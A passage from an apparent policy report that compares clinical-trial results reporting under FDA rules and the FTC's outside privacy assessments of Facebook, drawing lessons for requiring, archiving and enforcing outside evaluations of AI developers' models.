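Reporting of antidepressant trials improved less. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%). Of the remaining eight, six were unpublished and two appeared only in a single paper that combined their data, used a different statistical method and reported a positive result. For the older drugs, by the update's count, journals had accurately reported 4 of the 37 trials that were not positive (11%).

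The law probably helped, but medical journals had also started to require registration in 2005, and lawsuits and bad publicity had made selective reporting riskier. Turner and colleagues accept that much of the improvement might have happened without the new rules.

Compliance was also much worse outside the trials that led to drug approvals. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* covered 4,209 trials of all kinds whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors reported results on time for 41% of these trials, and for 64% when late reports are included. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31% of its trials on time.

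In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to mandatory reporting had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that the agency had issued only eight formal notices of non-compliance since 2021, and FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists no fine for any of them. The agency also refused a petition asking it to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

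Compliance was complete in Zou's sample and poor in DeVito's under the same law, most likely because Zou's team studied companies that needed FDA approval. A company seeking approval for a valuable drug has a strong reason to comply, while a university that finished a small trial three years ago has little to fear from an agency that does not fine anyone.

AI developers are currently more like the university, because they usually need no approval to release a model. If Congress required approval, as the MONITOR Act would, a regulator could refuse to consider a model until it had received every outside evaluation. Without that power, the regulator would have to be willing to impose fines.

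The FDA's archive is the feature most worth copying. Nobody can repeat the antidepressant study for AI, because no public body holds a complete set of evaluators' original reports. Developers could file these reports confidentially, which would protect trade secrets and dangerous details. Researchers could later compare them with what the public was told.

The designers of a drug trial choose its main outcome in advance, so a reviewer can usually tell whether the trial succeeded. Many AI evaluations end in a judgement about risk, so it would be harder to prove that a published version was misleading. The one-year deadline for drug trials would also be far too long for AI evaluations, because developers replace their models so quickly.

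### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Facebook case shows that a regulator can have the full report and still miss the problem. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook not to misrepresent how it shared users' data, and to have an outside professional assess its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

The assessment for the two years to February 2017 became public a year later in redacted form. In it, PwC (2018) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. But in late 2015, during the period assessed, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK* (2018).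 The privacy group EPIC (2018), which obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request, puts the number of people affected at 87 million.

It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the affair. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* notes that PwC may also have known and chosen not to inform the FTC. Whether Facebook withheld the information or PwC misjudged what to report, the FTC received a reassuring report. It opened an investigation only in March 2018, after journalists had exposed the affair.

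The design of the assessment made such a miss more likely. Facebook's management described its privacy programme and asserted that it worked, and PwC tested that assertion against criteria specific to the company. In the report for the previous two years, PwC listed its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection. If one of Facebook's controls required app developers to accept terms that banned them from selling data, an assessor could confirm that every developer had accepted the terms without discovering that one had sold the data anyway.

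In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. The order requires the assessor to gather and test evidence itself instead of relying mainly on management's assertions, and it bars Facebook from misleading the assessor. Protiviti (2021), a consulting firm, delivered the first assessment under the order in June 2021, with a copy to Facebook's independent privacy committee. When the FTC proposed further restrictions in May 2023, it cited gaps the assessor had found in the privacy programme. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, contested the proposal. Of the three regimes, this is the clearest example of a regulator using an assessor's findings against the company that paid for them.

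Like PwC, reviewers of AI developers' risk reports start from the company's own account of its safeguards. But METR publishes its disagreements, and AI evaluators often test the models themselves, so they rely less on management's claims. The bigger difference is that a binding order required Facebook to be assessed, while developers can still turn most AI evaluators away.

Lawmakers could borrow the ban on misleading assessors even if they let developers choose their own. A developer that hid a known incident from its assessor would then risk a penalty if the incident was discovered, whatever the assessor had concluded.
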